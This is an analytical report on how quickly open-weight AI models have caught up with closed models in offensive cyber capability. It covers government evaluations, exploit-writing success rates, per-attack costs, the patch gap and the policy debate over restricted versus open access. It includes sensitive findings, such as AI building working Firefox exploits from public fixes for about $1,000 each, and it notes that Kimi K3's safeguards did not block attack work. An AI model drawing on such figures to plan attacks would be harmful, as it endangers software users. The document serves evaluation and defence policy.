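Four months after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with its High safeguards, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which did about as well on the short tasks. GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long attack, which is closer to the operations OpenAI worried about when it set the High threshold. But AISI considers the long-attack result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model that stalls partway through an attack may also have the hacking skill for the next step but lack the persistence to continue.

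The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the estimate doesn't cover attacks on well-guarded companies. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. The estimate is of little use for judging Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever observed, because the open models matched closed models from before those jumps. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether later open models will make similar jumps.

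A lower price can make up for some of the difference in skill. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can tolerate frequent failures may prefer the weaker DeepSeek model at about a seventieth of the price of Opus, at least for work where repeated tries help.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the newest closed models

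Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest closed models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder, and its safeguards did not block work on exploits or attacks.

Kimi K3 also solved part of CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage planning on which GPT-5.3-Codex had scored zero in February. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* still puts the best closed models clearly ahead. Irregular attributes their lead more to the ability to keep a long operation on course and recover from setbacks than to knowledge of security. This fits AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long attack.

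GLM-5.3 followed in August, only four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, it wrote complete exploits for Chrome's V8 component in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On one of Anthropic's internal exploit-writing tests, it succeeded on 4% of tasks, Mythos Preview on 6% and Kimi K3 on none.

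Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index of cyber capability and estimates a longer lag for the same model. That lag would put GLM-5.3 level with the frontier models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic's figures are for exploit writing, and Z.ai may have brought GLM-5.3 closer to the frontier on that skill than on others. Together, the findings give little reason to think the gap has grown since July or narrowed much further.

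The most capable closed models have also improved. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network, by December. Help Net Security adds that Zero Energy's systems lacked the newest security updates, and that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

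If open-weight models took 4 to 7 months to match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, a comparable model would be available to download between January and April 2027, and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra could lose much of their value. This is only an extrapolation, and open models could take longer because Astra's success on Zero Energy depended on sustained work over many hours, where they have been weakest. By the time open models matched Astra, OpenAI would probably have a stronger model, so its safeguards would still restrict access to capabilities several months ahead of open models.

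### What defenders have done with the time

Altman planned to move on from product restrictions to defensive acceleration. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to defenders, and Anthropic up to $100 million. Much of this is access to the companies' own models, so the sums are a better measure of how much help is on offer than of how much defenders have been able to use.

The main published result is still the Glasswing partners' count of more than 10,000 flaws, which Fasano and colleagues describe as a head start over attackers. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone confirms that it is real and writes, tests and releases a repair, and the users install it. Meanwhile, a leaked list of unrepaired flaws would greatly help attackers. The number of repairs that users had installed before GLM-5.3 became available would be a much better measure of the head start.

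Many flaws remained. In one session of Anthropic's tests, human researchers working with GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, the component that runs web-page code. The model combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. According to Kumari, the researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers, the programs that let an operating system use that hardware.

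In October 2026, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Lambert, who writes about open models, takes this as a sign that the system is working, because more people are finding and repairing flaws. It could equally mean that flaws are being discovered faster than anyone can deal with them. Determining which is true would require figures for how quickly flaws are repaired, as well as a count of disclosures.

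#### The gap between a fix and an update

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program and work out what was wrong. Users remain exposed until they receive the update, a period security specialists call the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take considerable time and expertise.

The Epoch AI researchers tested whether GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox using only information that was public when each version came out. It succeeded on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt needed 12. The attacks let a malicious web page read files on a visitor's computer, which could expose saved passwords.

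An attacker starting from nothing would have to spend more than $1,000. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, undisclosed flaw. The researchers reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder. The researchers spent about another $100,000 on attacking Chrome, but those attempts failed. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to put such a page online and get victims to visit it.

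Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If fixes become public at random times during the week and reach users in the next update, users wait three and a half days on average. An attacker who needs two days to write an exploit would finish before the update in five cases out of seven, and one who needs twelve hours would do so in thirteen out of fourteen. With daily updates, the two-day attacker would never finish first, and the twelve-hour attacker would do so in half of cases. Many people also delay installing updates, which gives attackers more time.

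The patch gap complicates defensive acceleration, because every flaw that defenders repair in public gives attackers a clue. If Glasswing and Daybreak produce thousands of repairs but software makers don't ship them faster, the programmes could make more attacks possible in any given week. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep repairs private until they can release them, and to release them sooner. Keeping them private is awkward for open-source projects, which do most of their work in public. It may also eventually stop helping, because Anthropic has shown that its Mythos model can work out repairs to Windows from the compiled program alone. Ament and colleagues have not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

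In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", and to take old systems offline if they can't repair or monitor them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A large technology company might manage this, but a community bank may have to wait for a supplier's updates and check that each one won't interrupt payments. A better model for finding flaws won't remove those delays, so the training and support in OpenAI's commitment may help such organisations more than free use of its models.

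### Narrow gates or wide access

Glasswing was meant to give its partners time to repair their software before attackers had a model like Mythos Preview. AISI's estimate that closed models have had a lead of some months supports part of this reasoning. Whether that lead justified the drawbacks of narrow access depends on what happened during it. It would count in favor of narrow access if GLM-5.3 finds fewer flaws in software the partners checked than in comparable software they didn't, and if most users had the repairs by the end of August.

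Narrow access also makes more sense if criminals mostly depend on closed models. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that most documented criminal use of AI had so far involved closed models. But the record probably leaves out a good deal of open-model crime, because closed developers can watch for misuse and publish what they find, while nobody monitors private copies of open models such as GLM-5.3. The FBI later found that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX attackers' systems it examined, which points away from reliance on closed models.

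According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced tools for defence, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. It still accepted the need for some head start, and gave selected security partners GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models. Two weeks is long enough to repair a few urgent flaws, but probably not to find and repair most of those a new model can uncover.

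Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 after the July attack is the best example for Z.ai's side. OpenAI's trusted-access tiers are a compromise, though they still exclude people who can't or won't identify themselves. The case for wide access would be stronger if small teams with open models repaired many flaws that the large programmes miss, and if successful attacks didn't rise much after a capable model's weights became public.

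In autumn 2026, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed in the month after Z.ai released its weights. He was responding to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and to thezvi, who had predicted chaos.

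By the end of October, after the surge in disclosures and reported hacks, Lambert still largely held his view but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He describes costly disruption for companies with large digital products, but no collapse of public infrastructure. So far this is weak evidence for his side. Two months is a short time to judge, because victims can take months to notice an intrusion. The disclosures and reported hacks also don't show how much open-weight models contributed.

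Schneier argues that defence and attack can't be separated, for much the same reason that filters struggle with dual-use requests. If he is right, when a developer gives a community bank a strong tool for finding flaws, anyone who gets into the bank's account can use it to attack, however carefully the developer chooses its features. Restricting access would then mainly affect who gets both abilities first.

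Opus 5 is a partial exception because it is much weaker at writing exploits. A developer can sometimes offer more of one skill than the other, at least for a while. Stronger evidence against Schneier would be an open-weight model that finds and repairs flaws well but still exploits them poorly after skilled outsiders have tried to retrain it. GLM-5.3 can't provide that test, because Z.ai trained it on cyber tasks from the start.
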